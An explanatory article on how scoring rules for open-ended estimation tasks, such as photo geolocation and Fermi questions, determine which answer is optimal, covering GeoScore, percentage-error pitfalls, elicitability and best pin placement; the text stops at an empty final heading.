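# Scoring rules and metric validity for open-ended estimation tasks

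## What is an open-ended estimation task, and what must be decided to score one?

An open-ended estimation task asks for a quantity or a place without listing possible answers, so an answer can be nearly right. In one such task, a person or a computer program looks at a photograph and marks on a world map where the photographer stood. The mark may be 40 km off, or 4,000 km. In another, someone estimates how many piano tuners work in a city and answers 60 when the true number is 45. Whoever sets the task needs a rule that converts the size of the error into a score. The rule determines which answer is best to give when unsure, and two estimators with the same knowledge can get different scores.

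Researchers call the photo task geolocation. The piano-tuner problem is the standard example of a Fermi question, which asks for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. These questions are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to pose them. The usual method is to multiply guesses. Suppose a city of three million people has one piano for every hundred people, and each piano is tuned once a year. That makes 30,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does four a day, 250 days a year, does 1,000, so the city has enough work for about 30 tuners. Any of those inputs could be off by a factor of two, so a sensible estimator would treat 30 as a best guess within a wide range.

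If the same question is multiple choice, with the options 10, 30, 100 and 1,000, the examiner needs only an answer key. If the truth is 30, then 10 and 1,000 are equally wrong, with no credit for a near miss. Open questions can be marked this way too. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on street-level imagery, marks its place-naming questions strictly, so "Kenya or Uganda" earns nothing even when the place is in Kenya.

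To give partial credit, someone must decide what "near" means. For locating a photograph, distance on the ground is the obvious measure to consider. For estimating the number of piano tuners, the task doesn't determine whether to measure error as a difference or a ratio. If the true number is 30, guesses of 15 and 60 miss by 15 and 30, so the first has half the error of the second when measured as a difference, but both are off by a factor of two, so they are equally good when measured as a ratio.

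### Measuring how far off a pin is

The online game GeoGuessr, released in 2013, is the popular form of the photo task. It places a player somewhere in Google Street View. The player looks around for clues, such as the script on a sign, the side of the road people drive on, or the vegetation, and then marks a guess on a map. In most modes, the player can also move along the road. A classic game has five rounds, each worth up to 5,000 points. On scoring, GeoGuessr's help page states only the principle that closer guesses earn more points.

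Research on geolocation starts from the great-circle distance, the length of the shortest path between two points along the surface of a sphere. Subtracting coordinates would not do, since a degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north. The haversine formula corrects for this. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, differences Δφ in latitude and Δλ in longitude, and the Earth's radius r, which Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, set at 6,371 km, the distance is

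d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ).

No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart by this measure. Mao and colleagues use a slightly flattened sphere, which is closer to the Earth's true shape, but they put the difference at under 0.6 per cent, or at most about ten points out of 5,000.

A test set yields hundreds or thousands of such distances, which must then be summarized. One summary is threshold accuracy, the share of answers that fall within a fixed distance of the truth. The field has settled on five thresholds, which *X Marks the Spot* (2026) traces to work by Hays and Efros in 2008. The table gives these thresholds and their customary names, along with the results that *GeoSearch* (2026) lists for Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The oldest system in the table is *PlaNet* (2016), an early neural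 network for the task. GeoRanker, a recent method, ranks candidate locations by distance, and GeoSearch adds a reverse image search of the web to GeoRanker.

| Radius | Customary name | PlaNet | GeoRanker | GeoRanker with GeoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 8.5% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| 25 km | city | 24.8% | 36.5% | 55.1% |
| 200 km | region | 34.3% | 54.8% | 67.1% |
| 750 km | country | 48.4% | 72.9% | 79.8% |
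| 2,500 km | continent | 64.6% | 86.7% | 89.6% |

The amount of progress depends on the row. From PlaNet to GeoRanker, the country figure rises by more than 24 points while the street figure barely changes. The web search then more than doubles the street figure but adds only three points to the continent figure.

The names of the radii are also only approximate. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reports that its system, trained on GeoGuessr locations, places 94.5 per cent of its guesses within the "country" radius but only 92.0 per cent in the right country. Every threshold makes the score change abruptly. With a 25 km threshold, a miss of 24 km scores the same as a perfect hit, and a miss of 26 km scores the same as one on the wrong continent.

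Averages avoid the cliff, but the mean and the median can differ widely. The mean error is the sum of the distances divided by their number, and the median error is the middle distance when they are ranked by size. A few pins on the wrong continent can dominate the mean, while the median reflects the typical case. On the same 5,000 locations, PIGEON's mean error is 251.6 km and its median error is 44.4 km. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the mean well above the median for every model they tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean error of 141 km on their street scenes, but its median error must lie between 1 km and 25 km, because it placed 49 per cent of the scenes within 1 km and 82 per cent within 25 km.

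Zhang and Cheng interpret the gap between the mean and median error as a sign that models do either extremely well or extremely badly, depending on whether they find a decisive clue. They may be right, but a mean far above the median shows only a long tail of large errors. We would need the full distribution to show that moderate errors are rare.

### The GeoGuessr score

The most common single number in current work is a copy of the game's own scoring. GeoGuessr does not publish its formula, so Haas and colleagues inferred one from game results. Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *OpenStreetView-5M*, then adopted it for their benchmark of 210,122 test images from street level, under the name it now carries:

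GeoScore = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7), with d in kilometres.

A perfect pin earns 5,000 points. An error of 150 km earns 4,522, an error of 750 km earns 3,025, and an error of 2,500 km earns 937. The score halves with every additional 1,034 km or so. Each additional kilometre lowers the score by about 3.3 points near the target and by about 0.6 at 2,500 km, so the rule clearly separates a near miss from a moderate one but barely distinguishes two very distant guesses. Astruc and colleagues found that randomly placed pins averaged 120 points on a sample of 50 images, and that their 80 human annotators averaged 1,009.

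Astruc and colleagues defend the formula with a thought experiment. One model places nine photographs accurately and puts the tenth in New Zealand when the answer is Ireland, a miss of 20,000 km. Another misses every photograph by 2,000 km. If the nine good answers are exact, both models have a mean error of 2,000 km, and any slip in the nine makes the first model look worse. GeoScore gives the first about 4,500 points and the second about 1,300. Astruc and colleagues think this ranking is right because the first model is plainly better at geography, and for measuring geographic knowledge it probably is. Someone sending out a rescue helicopter might care more about the one large miss. Users of the benchmark hedge by reporting several metrics. *HierLoc* (2026) follows the benchmark's official protocol of mean error, GeoScore and accuracy by administrative area, and adds the median.

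A benchmark scores each pin and then averages the scores, which is not the same as scoring the average error. Putting PIGEON's mean error of 251.6 km into the formula gives 4,224 points, but its actual average score was 4,525. Mao and colleagues make the reverse conversion, from their best model's 4,352 points to a distance of 207 km, and warn that this is not the model's mean error.

### From knowledge to a score

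An estimator's belief distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible true answers, based on what it knows. A person's may be as vague as "probably Mexico, possibly Peru", while PlaNet divides the globe into cells and outputs an explicit probability for each. Most tests don't collect the belief distribution, only a report, which is the answer the estimator submits for scoring. In GeoGuessr the report is a single pin, and in other tests it may be an interval or a whole distribution. The decision rule is how the estimator turns its belief distribution into a report, for instance by naming the most probable place or by hedging, which means choosing a compromise between several places. The scoring rule compares the report with the truth and produces either a score, where higher is better, or a loss, such as error in kilometres, where lower is better.

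Before the truth is known, the estimator can only work with the expected score of a report: the score it would earn under each possible truth, multiplied by the probability of that truth, and summed. Zhang and Cheng mention a model that recognises Spanish colonial architecture, which would suit Mexico City, Lima or Madrid. Give these three, for illustration, probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Lima lies about 4,250 km from Mexico City and Madrid about 9,060 km, so a pin on Mexico City would earn 289 points if the truth were Lima and 12 if it were Madrid. Its expected GeoScore is

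0.5 × 5000 + 0.3 × 289 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 2,589.

A pin on Lima has an expected score of about 1,646 points. For a pin halfway between Mexico City and Lima, in the Pacific Ocean, the expected score is about 960. An estimator who chooses the ocean pin knows exactly as much as one who chooses Mexico City but expects little more than a third of the points. If the loss were the square of the distance, the ocean pin would have a better expected result than the Mexico City pin.

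A metric can mislead at every link in this chain, starting with the knowledge, which may not be the kind the test is meant to measure. Astruc and colleagues note that GeoGuessr players recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of the Street View car. After looking through the images in Im2GPS3k, they also judged that 35 per cent cannot be localised from their content. A system that does well on those images may just have learned where Flickr users tend to take photographs.

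The decision rule can hide knowledge that the estimator has. PlaNet placed roughly twice as many photographs correctly, at every level from street to country, when it was scored on the best of its five most probable cells instead of the first alone. Part of that gain comes from having five attempts, but the right answer was often in the belief distribution, and a score based on one pin gave no credit for it.

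Sometimes a model gives no estimate. Mao and colleagues allowed models to answer "I do not know" and scored that answer zero. On 80 locations chosen by the researchers, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points and GPT-5.4 averaged 4,221. But GPT-5.2 declined to answer 57 times, and it averaged 4,324 on the other 23 locations. Its low overall average therefore reflects both how well it locates a scene and how willing it is to answer. The higher average doesn't show that it locates scenes better than GPT-5.4, since it may have answered only the easy ones.

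The scorer must also decide how to convert error into points. In GeoGuessr the conversion depends on the map, so the same score on two maps can reflect different errors. Mao and colleagues describe the constant as a tenth of the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains the map, and that diagonal is 14,917 km for the world map. An error of 150 km would score 4,522 points there, but only 1,839 on a map with a diagonal of 1,500 km. In *"World Map Scoring" option as a checkbox for mapmakers*, a request on the game's feedback board, toro3317 complained that some mapmakers added locations near the poles merely to stretch the map and raise everyone's scores slightly. Stretching the map also widened the circle within which a guess earns the full 5,000 points. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, which describes a test of AI models on GeoGuessr maps, gives the radius of that circle as 25 metres or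 0.001 per cent of the distance between the map's two farthest locations, whichever is larger. GeoGuessr has since let mapmakers set the radius themselves.

Interpreting a score on an estimation task therefore requires answering two questions. The first is how an estimator with given beliefs should answer to score best under the rule. The second is whether the score is evidence of knowledge of the subject, skill at tailoring answers to the rule, or something else the test inadvertently measured.

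## Which answer does each kind of error measure reward?

Suppose an estimator must give a single number, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, and knows how the scorer converts error into loss. The optimal report is the number with the smallest expected loss under the estimator's belief distribution. A few lines of algebra give this number for the common error measures.

### Four losses and their optimal reports

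If an estimator reports x and the unknown true number is Y, the loss under squared error is (x − Y)². The expected loss equals (x − m)² plus the variance of Y, where m is the mean of the estimator's belief distribution. The variance does not depend on x, so the best report is the mean.

Absolute error, |x − Y|, rewards reporting the median instead. Raising the report slightly moves it away from every possible true value below it and towards every one above it, by the same amount. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the report, so the estimator should stop where half lies on each side.

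Sometimes an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other, as when a caterer runs out of food rather than having leftovers. Suppose the penalty for each portion too few is nine times the penalty for each portion too many. Raising the order lowers the expected penalty until the probability that demand exceeds the order is a ninth of the probability that demand falls below it, which happens at the 90th percentile of demand. In general, if the penalty is α for each unit too low and 1 − α for each unit too high, the optimal report is the α-quantile, the number with probability α below it.

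A hit-or-miss rule, such as threshold accuracy in geolocation, gives full marks to any report within a tolerance c of the truth and none to the rest. The report with the highest expected score is the midpoint of the window of width 2c that contains the most probability.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) collects these results and proves them in general form. Gneiting also notes that the choice of error measure matters little when the belief distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the mean, the median and the midpoint of the densest window are then the same number. The beliefs behind Fermi estimates are rarely symmetric, since a belief that is uncertain by a factor of two extends twice as far above the best guess as below it.

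### A worked Fermi example

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the unknown number follows a normal distribution, describes this kind of belief. If the median is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 1 on the natural-log scale, the estimator gives about a 68 per cent chance that the truth lies between 368 and 2,718, which are the median divided and multiplied by e ≈ 2.718. In symbols, the unknown number is Y = 1000·e^Z, where Z is a standard normal variable.

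For squared error, the optimal report is the mean. The average of e^Z is e^(1/2), so the mean is 1,000 × 1.649 = 1,649. The few very large values that the estimator can't rule out pull the mean well above the median.

The optimal report under absolute error is the median, 1,000. Squared log error, (ln x − ln Y)², is squared error on the log scale, so the optimal ln x is the mean of ln Y. That mean is ln 1000, which again gives a report of 1,000. The two reports agree here only because the belief is symmetric on the log scale. An estimator who gives 60 per cent probability to 100 and 40 per cent to 10,000 should report 100 under absolute error and 631, the geometric mean, under squared log error.

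Absolute percentage error is |x − Y|/Y. Dividing by Y gives a miss more weight when the true number is small, so the calculation is the same as for absolute error after reweighting the beliefs: divide the probability of each possible value by that value, rescale so that the total is 1, and take the median. The density of Z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and dividing by Y multiplies it by e^(−z), up to a constant. Completing the square gives

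e^(−z²/2) · e^(−z) = e^(1/2) · e^(−(z+1)²/2),

which is the same bell curve centred on −1 instead of 0. Its median is at z = −1, and the optimal report is 1000·e^(−1) = 368.

Squared percentage error, (x − Y)²/Y², is squared error weighted by 1/Y², so the estimator should report the mean of their distribution after reweighting it by 1/Y². If ln(Y/1000) follows a standard normal distribution, the reweighting moves its center from 0 to −2, and the best answer is 1000·e^(−2 + 1/2) ≈ 223.

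For a hit-or-miss rule, the answer depends on the tolerance. The density of Y, unlike that of Z, is proportional to e^(−(z+1)²/2), so it peaks at 368. With a tolerance of c either way, the best report is the midpoint of the window most likely to contain Y. That window has equal density at its two ends, which puts its midpoint at √(368² + c²). For a tolerance of 100, the best report is 381, which has a 13 per cent chance of a hit, against 8 per cent for a report of 1,000. For a tolerance of 500, it is 621. If the rule instead counts any answer within a factor of two as a hit, the window has a fixed width on the log scale and the best report is 1,000. Gneiting cites a proposal to judge survival predictions this way, counting "two months" as accurate if the patient died between one and four months later.

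| Loss | Optimal report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, too low costs nine times too high | 90th percentile | 3,602 |
| Absolute error divided by the report | median after multiplying probabilities by Y | 2,718 |
| Squared error | mean | 1,649 |
| Absolute error | median | 1,000 |
| Squared log error | geometric mean | 1,000 |
| Hit or miss, within 100 | midpoint of densest window | 381 |
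| Absolute percentage error | median after dividing probabilities by Y | 368 |
| Squared percentage error | mean after dividing probabilities by Y² | 223 |

Every number in the last column is based on the same knowledge. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) also uses a lognormal example, in which the forecaster knows the true distribution but still has to choose among three different optimal forecasts.

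The optimal reports differ more when the estimator is more uncertain. With a log standard deviation of σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and the optimal report for absolute percentage error is the median divided by e^(σ²). If the median is 1,000 and σ is 0.1, so that the estimator is usually right to within about 10 per cent, the optimal reports for squared error, absolute percentage error and squared percentage error are 1,005, 990 and 985, and the choice of measure hardly matters. The differences are much larger for very rough guesses. The forum post *One weird trick for estimating the expectation of Lognormally distributed random variables* considers a quantity that lies "somewhere between 1 and 100", and treats those limits as one standard deviation either side of 10 on a log scale. The mean is then about 141, above the top of the range, and the optimal report under absolute percentage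 error is about 0.05, far below the bottom.

### Why percentage errors reward low answers

A positive guess that is too low can't miss by more than 100 per cent, while a guess that is too high can miss by any percentage. If a guess is 1,000 and the truth is 10,000, the error is 90 per cent. If the truth is 100, the error is 900 per cent, although the guess is off by a factor of ten in both cases.

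In the example above, reporting the median gives an expected error of 113 per cent, and reporting 368 gives 68 per cent. Someone who knows nothing and writes "1" has an expected error just under 100 per cent, which is lower than that of an estimator who did the work and reported the median.

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, illustrate the problem with dice. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but a forecaster who wants the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) should always predict 2. That gives an average error of 52 per cent, against 71 per cent for 3.5. A 2011 SAS blog post, *tumbling dice*, lists four alternatives they examined. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome makes 5 the best prediction. Dividing by the average of forecast and outcome, or by the larger of the two, gives 4. Capping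 each error at 100 per cent gives 3. Predictions of 3 and 4 are at least medians, since any number from 3 to 4 has half the rolls on each side.

This matters because percentage error is widely used. In three surveys of businesses published from 1995 to 2007 and summarized by Gneiting, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, says that practitioners generally don't know that it systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and he recommends the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to outcome instead. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), papers at leading machine-learning venues also use MAPE where it is clearly inadequate, because researchers mistake it for a generic measure of forecasting error.

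MAPE also has more basic faults. Kolassa points out, in an answer on Stack Exchange's statistics site, that percentages of a temperature are meaningless and that a single true value of zero makes MAPE undefined. Some forecasting software drops the zeros, so predictions for those periods don't affect the score.

The error measure also affects whether the best forecasts of the parts add up to the best forecast of their total. Kolassa's *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) considers two independent quantities with the same skewed distribution, each with mean 2. Under squared error, the best forecasts are 2 for each quantity and 4 for their sum. Under absolute error, they are 1.678 each, which add up to 3.356, but the best forecast of the sum is 3.672. Under MAPE, they are 0.693 each, which add up to 1.386, but the best forecast of the sum is 2.674, nearly double. A manager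 who rewards low MAPE therefore can't also expect the shop forecasts to add up to the regional forecast.

### Naming the rule or the summary

Gneiting's paper opens with a simulation of what happens when nobody specifies which kind of answer they want. He generated 100,000 days of prices for a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05.

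The pessimist and the optimist ignore the data, yet each beats the statistician, who knows the process perfectly, on at least one error measure. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and about a twentieth of the statistician's absolute percentage error. When Gneiting divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist has the lowest error.

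The statistician's mistake was to report the mean every time. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who has the same knowledge but reports the optimal forecast for the error measure being used. For absolute error that is the median, which is 0.455 times the mean in this process, and his loss is 0.86, the lowest of the four. Absolute percentage error has no sensible optimum here, because prices can be so close to zero that the expected error keeps falling as the forecast shrinks. Mr. Bayes therefore reports 0.0000000001, which gives an error of 100 per cent.

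Gneiting therefore argues that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the scoring rule in advance or name the summary wanted, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, and then score with a rule that fits it. He also argues that a competition using several rules with different optimal answers should let participants submit a separate answer for each. He quotes a complaint by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that organizers ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters report a mean and others a median or a mode.

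*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked for a single figure for tomorrow's maximum temperature but had no policy on which figure it should be. A team there chose an error measure based on which errors seemed to bother the public. It judged five misses of 1°C better than four perfect forecasts and a miss of 4°C, and a 9°C miss followed by a perfect forecast better than misses of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error reverses the first ranking, and squared error reverses the second. The team chose Huber loss, which grows quadratically for errors up to 3°C and linearly beyond that. It gives both rankings the team wanted, and its optimal report generally lies between the median and the mean.

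A scoring function is consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary minimizes expected loss whatever the belief distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other report has a higher expected loss. A summary is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, provided the variance is finite, but it isn't the only such rule. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, under mild conditions, the rules for the mean are exactly those of the form

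S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards. The loss is the height of the curve at the truth above the tangent line drawn at the report. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives back squared error. Choosing φ(t) = −ln t gives y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of truth to report. Its expected value is smallest where 1/x equals the mean of Y divided by x², which is at x equal to the mean. In the lognormal example this rule therefore rewards 1,649, the same answer as squared error. Measuring errors as ratios doesn't by itself favour low answers. The trouble with MAPE comes from the particular way it weights them.

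For the α-quantile the corresponding rules are

S(x, y) = (1[x ≥ y] − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is any increasing function and the bracket 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if the report is at least as large as the truth and 0 otherwise. With α = 1/2 and g(t) = t this is half the absolute error. With g(t) = ln t it is half the absolute log error, which also rewards the median. An examiner who wants medians can therefore use either one. For a Fermi quiz that asks about both piano tuners and grains of sand the log version is the sensible choice, because with plain absolute error the grains of sand would decide the average.

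### Summaries that no rule can elicit

Some summaries have no consistent scoring function. In *Coherence and elicitability*, Ziegel (2013) gives a short proof of a condition that every elicitable summary must meet, which she credits to Kent Osband. Suppose the report t is optimal under both belief A and belief B. The expected loss under a mixture of A and B is a weighted average of the expected losses under each, so t is optimal under the mixture too. An elicitable summary that has the same value for A and B must therefore have that value for every mixture of them.

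The variance fails this test. A distribution with all its probability on 10 has a variance of zero, and so does one with all its probability on 20, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, also fails. This was awkward for banking regulators who were considering it as their standard measure of risk. One can still obtain the variance by asking for the mean of Y and the mean of Y², which are both elicitable, and calculating it from them.

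The mode, or most probable value, meets Osband's condition but still can't be elicited in general. It can be elicited when there is a finite list of possible answers. As Frongillo and Kash note in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015), a loss of 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one then makes the most probable option optimal. A count of piano tuners is a whole number, so exact matching would work in principle. But in the lognormal example, the best guess would be exactly right only about once in 1,500 questions, so a test would need a very large number of questions to distinguish a good estimator from a bad one.

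For a continuous quantity, such as a weight or a distance, the chance of an exact match is zero, so every report scores equally badly. Allowing a small tolerance helps, but the optimal report is then the midpoint of the window containing the most probability, which may differ from the mode. In the example, with a tolerance of 100, the midpoint is 381 and the mode is 368. Shrinking the tolerance brings the two arbitrarily close but doesn't make them equal for every belief. Gneiting wrote that he didn't know whether another scoring rule would make the mode exactly optimal.

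No scoring rule always makes the mode of a continuous belief the best report. Heinrich proved this in 2014 for the case where the belief may have any density, including one with a spike too thin for any amount of data to reveal. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) showed that it is also true when beliefs are limited to a single peak. Two beliefs can be almost flat between 0 and 1,000, one with a barely perceptible peak at 300 and the other with one at 700. A rule for the mode must make 300 the better report under the first belief and 700 the better report under the second. As the peaks shrink, both beliefs approach the same flat distribution, so the two reports must have equal expected losses under that distribution. The same argument applies to any pair of reports and any interval around them, so for practically every true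 value, the loss would be the same whatever the estimator reported, and the rule could not reward reporting the mode.

Asking two questions makes it possible to elicit the variance, but that approach doesn't work for the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo, in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), found that the mode isn't even indirectly elicitable. An examiner who wants the "most likely value" of a continuous quantity must instead ask for the interval of a chosen width that is most likely to contain the value, or for the whole distribution, which needs a different kind of scoring rule.

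### What if the estimator has no exact distribution?

Hardly anyone who answers "about a thousand" has a lognormal curve in mind, so it is fair to object that the theory describes an ideal forecaster and explains little about real ones.

Much of the theory applies even when the estimator's beliefs are far vaguer. Suppose an estimator knows only that the answer might be 500, 1,000 or 2,000, and has no reason to prefer any of them. The mean is 1,167 and the median is 1,000. Absolute percentage error still favours a low answer. The best report is 500, with an expected error of 42 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for 1,000.

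An error measure can also influence which forecast is reported when it is used only to choose between methods. *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) states the dependence in its title, and Kolassa's later commentary adds that the distribution behind a forecast may be "only implicit". The measure still matters in that case, as R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) explains. Whoever picks the best of several methods by absolute error will favour those whose forecasts lie closer to the median of the data, even if no method was designed to produce medians. The post gives the example of products that sell only occasionally, for which a forecast of zero will always be among the most accurate by absolute error, though a shop that followed it would order nothing.

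The objection has more force where the optimal report depends on parts of the distribution that the estimator can barely judge. Suppose the estimator in the lognormal example decides that values above 10,000, which had a probability of about 1 per cent, are impossible. The median falls only from 1,000 to 987, but the mean falls from 1,649 to 1,506. The best reports for percentage errors are sensitive to the low end instead. Ruling out values below 100, also about 1 per cent of the probability, raises the best report for absolute percentage error from 368 to 415, and for squared percentage error from 223 to 326. Probably no one can judge the number of piano tuners well enough to settle such differences. Taggart recommends the optimal report under Huber loss partly because it does not depend on the shape of the distribution far from its centre. The median has the same advantage, which is a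 good argument for using rules that reward it when estimates are rough.

Imperfect estimators also complicate Gneiting's advice to name a summary and use any consistent rule. If two forecasters use their information ideally, and one knows everything the other does and more, every consistent rule ranks the better-informed one higher. But Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, concede that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, and two rules for the same summary can then rank them differently. They propose checking all the rules together. Every consistent rule for the mean is a weighted mixture of simple rules, each of which penalizes a report only when it and the outcome fall on opposite sides of a particular cut-off. They plot the average loss at every cut-off in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster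 does at least as well under every consistent rule for the mean. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which errors the scorer cares about.

Error measures may disagree only modestly in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between them when ranking forecasting methods by average performance. Under the formulas, small discrepancies are expected when uncertainty is small, because the optimal reports differ by only 2 per cent at a log standard deviation of 0.1. The choice of measure matters much more for a Fermi question that an estimator can answer only to within a factor of three.

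## Where should an uncertain guesser put the pin?

Places have no order from lowest to highest, so it isn't obvious what their median would be, and on a curved surface even their average is unclear. The best pin is still the one with the highest expected score, or the lowest expected loss, as with single numbers.

### The best pin under each rule

If the loss is distance, moving the pin one kilometre straight towards a place reduces the error there by one kilometre, whether the place is near or far. Each place therefore pulls on the pin with a force equal to its probability, and the best pin is where the pulls cancel out, at the geometric median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) use the same picture, with equal pulls, to study the geometric median as a way of combining votes in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. They show that on a flat surface the geometric median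 is unique unless all the places lie on a single line, where it reduces to the ordinary median. The best pin can also be on one of the places, if the combined pull of the others is no greater than that place's own probability.

If the loss is squared distance, the pull grows with distance, as with a stretched spring, so the remotest places pull hardest for their probability. The best pin is then the average position. To find it on a globe, treat each place as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth, average the arrows according to their probabilities, and put the pin where the average arrow points. For a pin z and a true place x, both written as arrows of length 1,

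|z − x|² = 2 − 2 z·x,

and the expected value is 2 − 2 z·m, where m is the average arrow. This is smallest when z points in the same direction as m. Strictly, this pin minimizes the squared straight-line distance through the Earth. Squaring the distance along the surface gives a slightly different point, but the difference is small unless the places are very far apart. Averaging latitudes and longitudes is a worse shortcut. Two places in Fiji at 179° east and 179° west have an average longitude of 0°, on the other side of the world.

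Under threshold accuracy, the best place for the pin is the centre of the threshold-radius circle that contains the most probability. Places outside that circle add nothing to the pin's expected score, even if they are just beyond its edge.

GeoScore falls between these cases. Its slope shrinks with distance, so a place 1,035 km from the pin has half as much influence on where the pin should go as an equally probable place close to it, and a place 3,000 km away has about 13 per cent as much. Within a few hundred kilometres, the influence is nearly constant. An estimator who knows the region can therefore treat GeoScore almost like mean distance, but for an estimator who is choosing between continents, the distant alternatives hardly affect where the pin should go.

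### Two places 3,000 km apart

Suppose the scene in a photograph could be at A, with a probability of 60 per cent, or at B, with a probability of 40 per cent, and that A and B are 3,000 km apart. If the pin is x km from A on the line to B, its expected distance from the truth is

0.6x + 0.4(3000 − x) = 1200 + 0.2x,

which is smallest at x = 0. The expected squared distance, 0.6x² + 0.4(3000 − x)², is smallest at x = 1,200. (Averaging the arrows puts the pin 1,195 km from A instead.) The table compares four pins. Its second row gives the square root of the expected squared distance, to keep the units in kilometres.

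| | At A | 1,200 km from A | Midpoint | At B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1,200 km | 1,440 km | 1,500 km | 1,800 km |
| Root of mean squared distance | 1,897 km | 1,470 km | 1,500 km | 2,324 km |
| Chance of landing within 25 km | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of landing within 2,500 km | 60% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Expected GeoScore | 3,268 | 1,942 | 1,830 | 2,402 |

The best pin is at A under mean distance, GeoScore and the 25 km threshold. With the 2,500 km threshold, any pin on the line between 500 and 2,500 km from A is a certain hit, and the midpoint is the safest because it is within the threshold by 1,000 km for both places. One pin can cover both places only if they are no more than twice the threshold apart. Of the five customary thresholds, only 2,500 km is wide enough here, so at 750 km the estimator should still choose A.

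The penalty for hedging also depends on the rule. Moving the pin from A to the average position raises the mean distance by 20 per cent but lowers the expected GeoScore by 41 per cent.

If B were 9,000 km from A instead of 3,000 km, the best pin for squared distance would move from 1,200 km to 3,600 km from A, but the best pin for mean distance or GeoScore would stay at A. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the same contrast in voting. A single voter can move an average anywhere by reporting an extreme enough position, but a minority of voters can't move a geometric median arbitrarily far.

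### Why GeoScore never rewards a compromise between two places

Let p be the probability of A, D the distance between A and B, and L the constant 1,492.7 km. At a distance x from A on the line to B, the expected GeoScore is

f(x) = 5000 · [ p·e^(−x/L) + (1 − p)·e^(−(D−x)/L) ].

Differentiating either exponential twice gives the same exponential divided by L², so

f″(x) = f(x)/L²,

which is always positive. The function is therefore convex: its graph sags between A and B like a chain hanging from two posts, and the highest point must be at one end. In the example, the lowest point on the line is 1,803 km from A, where the expected score is 1,793.

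A pin off the line between A and B does no better than one on it. By the triangle inequality, a pin at a distance a from A is at least D − a from B. If a is no more than D, the pin does no better than the point on the line at the same distance from A. If a is more than D, the pin is farther from A than B is, so it does no better than a pin on B. The best pin is therefore always A or B, whichever is more probable, on a globe as well as on a flat map.

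When A and B are equally probable, every pin on the line between them has the same mean distance, 1,500 km in the example. But the expected GeoScore is 2,835 at either end and 1,830 at the midpoint, so under GeoScore an estimator with no preference between the two places should pick one at random rather than choose a point between them.

The proof requires only that the score falls with distance, and falls more slowly as distance grows. Changing the constant L, as GeoGuessr does for smaller maps, doesn't affect the result. Threshold accuracy doesn't meet the second condition, because it stays level up to the threshold and then drops all at once. The level stretch lets a guesser score higher by hedging.

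A related argument covers any number of places, provided that one of them, A, has a probability p of at least one half. Suppose the pin is at a distance a from A. Moving it to A reduces A's contribution to the expected distance by p·a. The move takes the pin at most a farther from any other place, so the other places add at most (1 − p)·a. Since p is at least one half, the expected distance cannot rise. The expected GeoScore cannot fall either, because the gain from A is 5000·p·(1 − e^(−a/L)) and the loss from the other places is at most 5000·(1 − p)·(1 − e^(−a/L)). In the earlier example of Spanish colonial architecture, Mexico City had 50 per cent, so no other point has a better expected result under either rule.

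### Three places and no majority

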